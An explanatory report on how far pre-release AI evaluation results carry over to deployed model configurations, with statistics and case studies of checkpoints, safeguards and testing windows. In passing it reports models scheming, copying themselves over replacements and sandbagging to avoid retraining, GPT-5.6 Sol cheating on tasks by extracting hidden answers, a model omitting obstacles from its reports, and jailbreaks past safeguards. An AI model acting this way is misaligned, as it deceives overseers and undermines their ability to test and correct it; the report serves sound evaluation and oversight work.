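# How far AI evaluation results carry over to the system actually deployed

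## What an evaluation result says, and about which system

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, and regulators, customers and researchers use them to judge systems already in use. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, an outside evaluator tested an early version for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge) and advised against deploying that version. Anthropic released a later version, which schemed about half as often in one test setting and showed no significant difference in another, according to Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*.

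Apollo Research's advice was about the early version. Anyone deciding about the public version needs either a new test or a good reason to think the old result carries over.

### The parts of a configuration

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts step by step. A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a copy of those weights saved at one point in training. Developers save many checkpoints and often keep training after outside testers have started work, so one product name can cover several checkpoints.

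The same model weights can be run in many ways. The operator usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's messages. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that lets it act in several steps, call tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, or divide a task into pieces. Safeguards against misuse or harm include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring use. The configuration is everything that determines a system's behavior: weights, system prompt, tools, scaffold, compute budget, safeguards and the serving software that delivers the answers.

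One model name can therefore refer to several systems. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (the name suggests that guardrails were removed) and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. Results from the ordinary and railfree versions would both be reported as results "for GPT-5.6 Sol".

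The compute budget can change a score substantially. The December 2024 preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a set of abstract puzzles when it ran within the benchmark's standard cost limit. With 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

Safeguards are the part of a system that most often differs between test and product, often on purpose. A system card is a report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran the tests on challenging conversations without system-level safeguards because it wanted to know whether the model's own behavior met its standard. The card's jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around refusals, also left out the classifiers that protect the product. In 2025, Anthropic and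 OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic disclosed that it had used OpenAI's developer interface with some external filters relaxed, and warned that many of its findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can have further instructions and filters.

It is a reasonable guess that the product is safer than the bare model against misuse, since a filter can block an answer that the bare model would give. But this remains a guess until someone tests the filters, and a system prompt or a new tool can change behavior in ways unrelated to filtering.

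The system tested is sometimes close to the one deployed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran the final rounds of Claude Sonnet 4.5's biosecurity evaluations on the same model version that it released. The weights in those tests therefore matched the released weights, but the rest of the configuration may not have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that for many risks the procedures and controls around a model matter as much as the model itself.

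### From the tested system to the deployed one

Some notation makes the problem easier to see. Let c be the configuration that the evaluator tested and c′ the one that people now use. Let m be the quantity of interest, say the percentage of runs in which the system deceives its user, with the tasks and the scoring rule held fixed. The evaluation gives an estimate of m(c). The decision depends on m(c′), and

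m(c′) = m(c) + [m(c′) − m(c)].

The evaluation supplies the first term on the right. It contains no information about the second.

Suppose a company considers a deception rate of 20% unacceptable and measures a rate of 12% in the tested configuration c. It can conclude that the deployed configuration c′ is acceptable if it knows that the changes between the two add less than 8 points. More generally, if B is the most that the changes could add and T is the dangerous level, the conclusion holds when m(c) + B < T. The safety margin is the distance between the measured result and the dangerous level, kept to allow for untested changes. Measurement error reduces this margin. If the true rate could be 15%, only 5 points remain to cover changes made after the test.

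People tend to skip B when the score is comfortable and the update is described as minor. A wide margin between m(c) and T can absorb a large B, but further testing on c can't measure B, because B depends on how a particular change affects behavior. Ten thousand more test items would shrink the error on m(c) and leave B as unknown as before. An update that takes little engineering effort or changes few weights may still have a large effect on m.

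The bound therefore needs its own evidence. The most direct evidence comes from testing both configurations. Without such a test, the bound can be based on how much similar changes moved similar results in the past, or on knowledge of the change itself (a server migration that provably leaves every output identical has B = 0). OpenAI allows for such differences in its card for GPT-6 Astra, where it warns that comparison values for older models may come from later versions of those models and may vary from the values it published at their launch.

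### Equal scores, different systems

A deeper reason why a good score cannot stand in for the bound is that models with the same score can still behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied what happens when a developer trains the same model repeatedly. They call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data, meaning examples of the same kind as the training data that the developer set aside for testing. The developer then cannot tell from the held-out score which of these models training has produced. This hardly matters if the models behave alike everywhere, but if they differ under other conditions, the developer has in effect drawn one at random.

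Their clearest experiment used image recognition. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the same photographs with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance details of training. The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those test photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

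The spread between copies matters more here than the fall in the average. Pixelation makes the task harder for every copy, so an evaluator could have found the fall by testing any one of them on pixelated images. But two copies picked at random would differ by something like 3.4 points on those images (2.4 times the square root of 2), on a base of about 20, and their ordinary scores would give no useful hint as to which was better. The correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the altered images was too weak to distinguish from zero.

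Successive checkpoints of a commercial model share nearly all of their training, so they may be much more alike than 50 networks trained from scratch. D'Amour and colleagues partly addressed this by also taking one large pretrained network and fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower task) 30 times, varying only the random details of that last stage. Standard accuracy averaged 86.2%, again with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On images with altered contrast the standard deviation was 1.9 points, so sharing a pretrained network did not make the models equivalent.

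Another case in the same paper is closer to the behavior that people now test for. Researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between the models' gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The models had not been trained to have or avoid these associations, and their accuracy was nearly useless for predicting how strong the correlation would be.

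A behavioral test of a frontier model has the same limit. The evaluator presents hundreds or thousands of situations and scores the responses. Many different sets of weights would produce the same score on those situations but behave differently in others. Two checkpoints can both deceive in 2% of test scenarios and still behave differently with real users, whose sessions are long, messy and full of tool use. Those sessions resemble the test scenarios about as much as the pixelated photographs resembled the clean ones. Six days after publishing its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a similar caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

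The figures from 2020 image classifiers can't be used to estimate how far two checkpoints of a 2026 model will diverge. Unlike a change of random seed, a developer's later training usually has a specific aim, and it could bring two versions closer together on the behavior in question or drive them further apart. Models with equal scores can still behave differently elsewhere, though, so D'Amour and colleagues' recommendation to test explicitly for the behavior one needs still applies.

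### Capability results and propensity results

How much a result is likely to differ in the deployed system, and in which direction, depends a good deal on the kind of result. A capability result shows what a system can do when someone pushes it to do its best, for example whether it can find and exploit a security flaw. A propensity result shows how often a system behaves in a certain way, for example how often it claims to have finished work it has not done.

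Capability results have a useful asymmetry. Elicitation is the effort that an evaluator spends on getting a model to show its full capability: better prompts, better tools, more attempts, more computing time. If s(w, e) is the score of weights w under elicitation e, then the capability of those weights is the highest score over all the elicitation that anyone could apply,

capability(w) = max over e of s(w, e).

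An evaluator tries only one or a few methods of getting a model to perform a task. Luck aside, the resulting score is at most the best that any method could get, so a success is a lower bound on what the model can do. Someone who later applies more effort to the same weights can still use the method that worked. Apollo Research applies this reasoning when it treats its scheming tests as an existence proof, since a model that schemes at any rate above zero must be capable of basic scheming.

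This lower bound is established only for the weights that were tested, and only for people with at least the evaluator's resources. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium on the puzzles where the preview had reached 76% and 88%. OpenAI had confirmed that the released o3 was a different model and that users would not get as much compute as the preview had used. The December scores remained accurate for the preview but did not set a lower bound for the released product.

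Failing to find a capability is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the failure may reflect the model's weights or only how the evaluator elicited the model's behavior. METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives an idea of how much the choice of scaffold can matter. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold and below one hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, though the comparison was preliminary and used a somewhat different set of tasks.

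Evaluators can strengthen a negative finding by showing that extra effort no longer improved results much. METR allowed the model 32 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, its highest limit to that date, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. OpenAI also assured METR that it had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically and that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, but METR states that it did not verify these assurances independently. Its conclusion that the model was not much more capable than measured therefore depends partly on OpenAI's word. The conclusion also covers only the techniques of late 2025, and a better scaffold built later may improve the model's performance.

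A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the group's assessments, includes one of a model snapshot that showed evidence of sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when testers used adversarial instructions to push it to evade the monitors. This result does not show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but it makes a low score harder to interpret.

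Propensity results have no such asymmetry, because a propensity is a rate under given conditions, and new training or a new system prompt can raise or lower it. In the settings where Apollo Research did not urge the model to pursue its goal at all costs, Claude Opus 4's scheming rate fell between the early snapshot and the release. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk, roughly the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's account that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports, and that OpenAI saw regressions in resistance to jailbreaks and adjusted the model's refusals in response. These comparisons are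 between successive models, a bigger change than most updates, but they show that a later version from the same developer can behave worse.

Many published results mix capability and propensity. Apollo Research acknowledges this about its own tests. In one version, it told the model to pursue its goal above everything else, hoping to override the model's inclinations and measure capability alone, but it now thinks this failed. If one model schemes in 70% of runs and another in 30%, both may be equally able to scheme, and the whole difference may lie in how inclined they are to do it. Only a variant in which the testers gave the model no goal seemed to Apollo to measure propensity cleanly. When someone applies a mixed score to a new configuration, it supports a lower bound on capability ("this model can scheme") but provides very little evidence about the rate.

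### When two results count as the same

If an evaluator tests both configurations and finds "no significant difference", that does not mean the two are the same, although many readers take it that way.

An ordinary significance test assumes that the true difference is zero, and the analyst rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. With few or noisy data, hardly any result is surprising. If the old version deceives in 10 of 100 runs and the new one in 14 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +13 percentage points. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes +12, which would mean that the rate had more than doubled.

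Averaging can hide differences too. When Apollo Research pooled its seven tasks in the strongly worded setting, the two versions of Claude Opus 4 did not differ significantly, but the released version did better on four of the tasks and worse on the other three. The pooled result therefore offers little reassurance to someone whose use of the model resembles one of those three.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two rates are about the same. Before looking at the data, the analyst states a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter for the decision. The test starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least δ in one direction or the other. The analyst runs two one-sided tests, one against "the new rate is higher by δ or more" and one against "the new rate is lower by δ or more", and declares equivalence only if the data reject both. At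 the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ. In the invented example, that interval runs from roughly −3.5 to +11.5 points, so with δ = 5 the analyst should report that the test was too small to establish either a difference or equivalence.

Statistical significance alone doesn't show whether an effect is large enough to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on safety benchmarks with and without scaffolds, using an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points fixed in advance. ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points. This effect was statistically significant but equivalent to zero within the margin, so by Gringras's standard it was too small to matter. In a smaller experiment, changing factual-recall questions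 from multiple choice to open answers lowered scores by 1.0 point. That effect was not significant, but Gringras could not establish equivalence because the data were consistent with a drop of more than 2 points.

The equivalence test's margin δ serves as B in the inequality m(c) + B < T, so it must be smaller than the gap between the tested system's score and the dangerous level. A margin of 2 points is small enough if the system scored 8 points below that level, but not if it scored 1 point below. When only a change for the worse matters, the analyst can drop one of the two one-sided tests, which makes the claim easier to support with the same data. The result applies only to the quantity tested. Gringras warns that his pooled figures conceal large differences between models on particular combinations of benchmark and scaffold, so equivalence on average doesn't establish equivalence for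 any one model. The procedure also requires runs on both c and c′, so someone must know exactly what the two configurations are and still have access to each.

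## Finding out which version was tested

To compare a tested version with a deployed one, a reader has to know which version the evaluator had. For an old result, the only remaining record of this is usually the developer's system card or the outside evaluator's report. Neither document has a standard form. A developer may identify the checkpoint in the introduction, in a footnote, in the paragraph about one tester, or nowhere.

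### Reading a card for the tested version

The tested and deployed systems must first have the same product name and version number, because a result reported only "for Astra" could belong to either of two versions. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and by 21 November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was reviewing a separate card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A report's wording can indicate which checkpoint was tested. "Final checkpoint" and "launched model" suggest the released weights, "near-final checkpoint" and "early snapshot" suggest other weights, and "a version of the model" could mean either. Developers also combine checkpoints in a single result. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of checking its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging and refusals. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from a pool that included two partly trained snapshots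 as well as the final one.

Pooling transcripts from different snapshots of a model makes the result less informative about the released version. Suppose a reviewer finds no sandbagging in any of 1,000 transcripts. After zero cases in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, here 0.3%. If only 250 of the transcripts came from the final snapshot, the limit for the released weights is 3/250, or 1.2%. Readers can calculate this second limit only if they know how many transcripts came from the final snapshot.

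Safeguards need a separate check, because a tester can have the same weights as the deployed model but different safeguards. In its system card for o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, OpenAI (2024) distinguished "pre-mitigation" models, research versions without the extra safety training, from "post-mitigation" models trained for launch. The pre-mitigation results are the better guide to what someone could do with the model after removing its refusals, but a poor guide to how often the product refuses.

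GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, shows how quickly a safeguard result can go out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypasses the safeguards for many different requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed the fix in the launch configuration. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly run the tests that would have verified this. AISI's jailbreak result therefore applies to an earlier set of safeguards, and the only public evidence that the launch configuration is fixed is OpenAI's statement. AISI also found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Because that result measures the model's capability,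 improving the filter around the same weights would not refute it.

Reported scores may also come from more than one setting. Fortune (2026) quotes a disclaimer in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Effort is the setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. If the best scores on two tests came from different settings, no user running a single setting would get both scores. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

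The dates and length of access help when the wording is vague. A tester who finished before the developer settled on a final checkpoint may have tested a different version, and a tester with only three days will have tried fewer ways of getting the model to perform. But the published lengths are imprecise. miclchen warns in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of published access times, that access seven days before launch does not imply seven days of evaluation. The compilation lists two figures for METR's work on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, 15 days from OpenAI's system card and three weeks from METR's own report.

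Last, a reader should look for a linking statement, which gives the developer's reason for applying results from an earlier checkpoint to the release. A useful one includes what changed after the test, which results the statement covers and the evidence for it. Most leave out the evidence.

### METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which produced the time-horizon estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes cited earlier, is a good case to practise on because METR published a dated record of its access in November 2025.

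| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 5 November | METR receives access to the same checkpoint with its reasoning visible, and sends OpenAI a list of questions about the model |
| 7 November | METR receives another checkpoint |
| 10 November | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 November | METR learns that the checkpoint of 7 November is to count as final |
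| 12 November | METR learns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations |
| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary version of its report |

METR describes the whole evaluation as taking two weeks. For the first three days it had only the early checkpoint, and for the next four it had the right checkpoint without knowing it. METR then received notice of the bug, which put its results so far in doubt. Someone who read only the two-week figure would probably assume that METR spent all of that time on the final model.

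METR states that the results in its report date from after the notice of 12 November, unless a passage clearly refers to an early checkpoint. The time-horizon estimate therefore belongs to the checkpoint that OpenAI had designated as final. Any results for that checkpoint in the draft of 14 November came from about two days of testing. METR may have continued testing after the draft, since its two weeks had not yet run out.

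The report kept some evidence from the early checkpoint, and how much this matters depends on what the evidence was used for. METR read many of that checkpoint's failed runs to find out whether the tasks were faulty. It identified seven problematic tasks, and leaving them out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. The older runs were suitable for this purpose because a task's faults don't depend on which checkpoint attempts it.

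Runs on an early checkpoint are weaker evidence about the final model. METR gave the model two large programming projects, each of which METR thought would take a skilled person more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each project, but an early checkpoint made three of those five. If the final checkpoint had made all five, the 95% upper limit on its success rate for each project would be 45% (the rate p at which (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05). With only two attempts, the limit is 78%.

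METR's search for sandbagging also mixed model versions. It examined 81 transcripts in which it could see the model's reasoning, 11 of them from an early checkpoint, and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. The mixing matters little here, since removing the 11 leaves 70. The sample was small in any case, and METR drew no confident conclusion from it.

METR describes neither the bug nor its repair. The record mentions no third checkpoint, which suggests that the fault lay in the software serving the model rather than in the weights, but that is a guess. OpenAI answered the critical questions one day before METR learned which checkpoint was final and two days before the notice about the bug, so it matters whether OpenAI later confirmed those answers. The checkpoint was also called "final" before release, so applying the result to the product still means relying on OpenAI's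 word that it shipped this checkpoint, and allowing for the product's own system prompt, scaffold and filters.

The OpenAI interface through which METR reached the model had no option to request several candidate answers at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action. METR raised its token limit to compensate, and it warns that direct comparisons of token use between models can mislead for this reason. A reader comparing token use across two METR reports could easily attribute a difference to the model's weights when it came from the interface.

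Few evaluators publish a record this detailed. Without it, the report's headline number would have been the same, but readers could not have known that METR had worked with two checkpoints and that there may have been a bug.

### The o1 system card of December 2024

The card that OpenAI published for o1 on 5 December 2024 had no list of checkpoints, so readers have to piece together which versions were tested from different sections. Near the start, OpenAI wrote that the evaluations covered the full family of o1 models and that exact numbers for the model in production might vary slightly. It was most specific much later, in the section on the Preparedness Framework, its scheme for rating catastrophic risks, where it described the tested model as "a near-final, post-mitigation model". Other sections show that METR had "an earlier checkpoint" and that outside red teamers (people who probe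 a model for harmful behavior) had various snapshots from October to early December. The US and UK government institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model", but the card left out their results.

Readers noticed the problem because some scores looked wrong. OpenAI had released a preview of the model, o1-preview, in September, and people expected the full version to do better. In the card, o1 had a success rate of 13% on college-level hacking exercises, compared with 25% for o1-preview. On professional-level exercises, the rates were 13% and 16%.

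Mowshowitz first drafted his review assuming that these were o1's results, then found out that many were not. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon had explained publicly that the Preparedness tests used an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and that the released o1 was better than the preview in every meaningful way. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI labelled a weaker model's results as o1's, published them alongside o1, and used them to support the claim that o1 was safe to release. He sent OpenAI questions and a draft on 11 December and had received no substantive reply two days later.

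Roon argued in defence that Preparedness tests exist to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. That explains why OpenAI might not bother to rerun them for a better score, but it makes the choice of checkpoint matter more. Mowshowitz pointed out that a safety decision needs an upper limit on what the model can do, but OpenAI described its results as a lower bound. Testing a weaker checkpoint widens the gap between the two.

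On 19 December OpenAI added a section to the o1 system card that named two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI had tested the release checkpoint for refusals, jailbreaks, factual errors and bias, and had also checked its written reasoning and its performance in other languages. The external red teaming and the Preparedness evaluations had used the older, near-final checkpoint. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, a model could ship only if its Preparedness rating was "medium" or lower after safety training, so the release depended on tests of the older checkpoint.

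OpenAI "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable" because, it said, the base model was the same and the changes after the near-final checkpoint were "incremental post-training improvements", mainly in following formats and instructions. (Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model responds.) OpenAI reported no comparison of the two checkpoints on the Preparedness tests.

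This reason is weak because better instruction following probably affected scores on those tests. OpenAI explained o1's poor hacking scores by saying that o1-preview followed instructions better, so the later training addressed the weakness that OpenAI blamed for the low scores. METR also estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw in its earlier checkpoint were probably spurious, including failures to use the supplied tools correctly. A model that keeps to a required format more reliably might avoid many of those.

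There is a better argument for the cybersecurity rating than the one OpenAI gave. OpenAI had rated o1-preview "low" on cybersecurity with scores of 25% and 16%, so the rating would have stood if the released o1 had only matched o1-preview. But Roon described a model that had surpassed o1-preview, and OpenAI published no measurement of the improvement, so it is unclear whether those scores left enough margin for the rating to hold.

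Mowshowitz's central complaint about the Preparedness tests was right, but his review misidentified the tested version in two other cases. He thought the refusal and jailbreak results came from a checkpoint other than the released one, whereas the revised card lists them as results for the release. He also thought METR had tested the final o1, although the original card already described METR's version as an earlier checkpoint. He made these mistakes after spending hours with the original card, which is fair evidence that it labelled the versions badly.

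The revised card still does not make clear which version produced any single red-team finding. In the new section, OpenAI assigned the external red teaming to the near-final checkpoint, but it kept the older passage in which red teamers had various snapshots over two months. The list of checkpoints also omits o1 pro, the other version Mowshowitz had asked about. By the time of the revision, OpenAI had already replaced the version of o1 it released. A footnote says that it launched an improved o1 on 17 December, which the card does not cover.

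The page is still marked "Updated: December 5, 2024", and only a footnote gives the date of the added section. Anyone relying on an old card should save a copy and compare it with the current one, because the wording that identifies the tested version may have changed.

OpenAI did better with its next reasoning model. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* again lists a near-final and a launched checkpoint, but OpenAI used the near-final one only for red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants. It also made a narrower claim, that the risk recommendations based on the near-final results "remain valid" for the release. This is easier to defend than a claim that the scores are the same, because a recommendation can stay the same when the underlying score changes. However, OpenAI still asked readers to accept its judgment without showing a comparison.

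### Whether a nearly identical checkpoint is good enough

Testing of earlier checkpoints continued after o1. Before OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, METR worked with an earlier checkpoint for seven days. OpenAI (2025) reports that METR ran quick experiments on it with a scaffold optimized for o1 and estimated a time horizon of around 30 minutes. OpenAI, however, ran its own automated Preparedness tests throughout training and again on the launched model.

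OpenAI also gave METR some of its internal results and helped interpret them, and METR found its own numbers in line with the benchmark scores it had seen. Such sharing can partly make up for testing an earlier version. If an outsider has reproduced the developer's results on one checkpoint, there is some reason to trust the developer's results on the next. But the card doesn't establish that the shared results covered both checkpoints.

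In April 2025 a former technical employee of OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then kept developing. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The newspaper's report was about cuts to safety testing time at OpenAI, from months to days, according to Semafor's summary of 11 April, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that testers had six months for GPT-4 and days for o3. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, defended the balance between speed and thoroughness and pointed to the efficiency of automated tests.

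Two versions of a model can be nearly identical in training, weights or behavior, but only nearly identical behavior answers the objection. The near-final o1 had the same base model as the released version, and OpenAI described the differences between them as incremental improvements. The two would usually be described as nearly identical, but an OpenAI employee thought they differed enough to explain away disappointing scores. The two versions of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research tested also came from the same model's training, yet their scheming rates differed in one setting.

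The former employee's objection has limits. A developer that finds a dangerous behavior early can still train it away, which produces a new checkpoint. Counting only tests of the final weights would discourage the early tests that make such repairs possible. METR goes further in its comments in the GPT-4.5 card, saying that tests of a fully trained model give outsiders only limited safety assurances and that testing during development may be important for stronger assurances.

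The objection is strongest against developers who test only an early checkpoint. A team can do the slow work on an early version, such as setting up the scaffold and removing faulty tasks, and then repeat the decisive tests on the final one. METR did roughly this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly because the bug made a second round necessary. The second round is short compared with the whole evaluation, but the developer has to leave time for it between choosing the final checkpoint and releasing it.

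### Access before release in 2025 and 2026

Published access times are scattered across system cards and evaluators' reports. The table's rows for GPT-4.5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol are based on documents from the developer or the evaluator. The other rows are based on a compilation by miclchen that quotes the system cards. It began as research by an AI model, which miclchen spot-checked and corrected, and miclchen asks readers to check the originals. The rows based on this compilation are leads to follow up and should not be the sole basis for a decision.

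| Model and release | Outside tester | Version tested | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Earlier checkpoint | 7 days of access | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | First checkpoint received 10 July; final version not identified in the compilation | Three weeks of evaluation | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Early snapshot | Access from 22 September | miclchen |
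| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Early checkpoint, then final | Two weeks of evaluation | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI and US CAISI | Not identified in the compilation | AISI 8 days from 13 November; CAISI one week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI, US CAISI and Apollo Research | Apollo received checkpoints on 24 and 26 January; others not identified in the compilation | AISI 3 working days; CAISI one week; Apollo not stated | miclchen |
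| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints | 2 to 9 April | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | METR | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | Not stated | METR |

CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio is an organisation that evaluates models on biology and biosecurity.

Most of the known testing windows run from a few days to about three weeks. GPT-5 had the longest. METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before release, which is about the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most such evaluations. The known windows don't show a steady decline, since METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. But all of them are far shorter than the six months that the Financial Times reported for GPT-4.

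Evaluators who have little time with a model may also report no result. Apollo Research received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 within three days, less than two weeks before launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. The absence of a scheming result from Apollo for that model is therefore not evidence that Apollo looked for scheming and found none.

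The version tested can closely match the released model for results on one subject but not for those on another. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI tested an early snapshot, while Anthropic ran the final rounds of its own biosecurity tests on the version it released. The match has to be judged separately for each result, because a label such as "tested before release" doesn't show which version was tested.

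GPT-5.6 Sol is the most clearly identified model in the table, but knowing the checkpoint does not guarantee a usable result. The model often cheated on METR's tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a very wide range of uncertainty. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Anyone comparing Sol with a later version would need to check that both results treat cheating the same way, as carefully as they check which weights were tested.

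### Missing rows

The table includes only arrangements that someone chose to disclose. miclchen notes that many models had outside testing for which nobody published a duration, so the known cases may not represent the industry. They could overstate or understate the typical length of testing, since a developer has reason not to disclose a rushed test, but a government institute with months of access may also publish nothing.

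Confidentiality agreements add to the uncertainty. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. Readers can't know how many reports, if any, failed such reviews.

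By autumn 2026, access had also become a diplomatic matter. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this to ITPro when it published its article. If the report is accurate, US officials may hold test results for these models, and details of which checkpoint they tested, that never appear in a system card.

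An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by waiting until a model is public. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's evaluations of public models. Testers of a public model don't depend on the developer to confirm that an early checkpoint resembles the product, and METR has noted that it can freely publish findings that rest only on public access. But the findings arrive after people have begun to use the model. Testers must also record the date and the exact model identifier, since a developer can update a public model too.

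If the documents don't specify which version was tested, the remaining step is to ask the developer which checkpoint produced the result, whether its weights are the ones now in service, which safeguards were active, and what the developer changed afterwards. OpenAI answered most of these questions when it revised the o1 card two weeks after release, following public criticism. Until the developer answers, it is safer to assume that an unlabelled pre-release result came from an earlier checkpoint.

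## Carrying a result from an early checkpoint to the released model

Running the same tasks on the early checkpoint and the released model is the surest way to learn whether the checkpoint's result still holds, but few such comparisons are public.

### Two versions of Claude Opus 4

In June 2025, Apollo Research published results for both an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and the released model, with Anthropic's permission. Each version attempted seven tasks in which scheming would help it reach a goal. In one, the model could try to copy itself over the model due to replace it. In another, it could deliberately answer questions badly to avoid having the knowledge trained out of it.

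Apollo ran the tasks with two kinds of prompt. The strong version gave the model a goal and told it that nothing else mattered. The weak version only stated the goal or, in the task about answering badly, gave no goal.

| | Strong goal instruction | Weak or no goal instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the released version schemed less | 4 | 5 |
| Tasks on which it schemed more | 3 | 1 |
| Rate over all seven tasks | No significant change | Roughly halved |

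Apollo calculated the overall rates by pooling the runs from all seven tasks and counting how many involved scheming. With the weak prompts, the 95% intervals for the two versions did not overlap, and the released version showed no measurable scheming on four tasks. Its overall rate was still higher than that of every model in Anthropic's smaller Sonnet line.

The counts of tasks that improved or got worse are less reliable than the pooled rates. For single tasks, Apollo called a change significant if the released version's rate fell outside the 95% interval around the early version's rate. This treats the released version's rate as exact, although it also comes from a limited number of runs. If both versions had the same number of runs, a task with no real change would be called significant about one time in six, rather than one in twenty. Some of the three apparent regressions and some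 of the improvements may therefore be noise.

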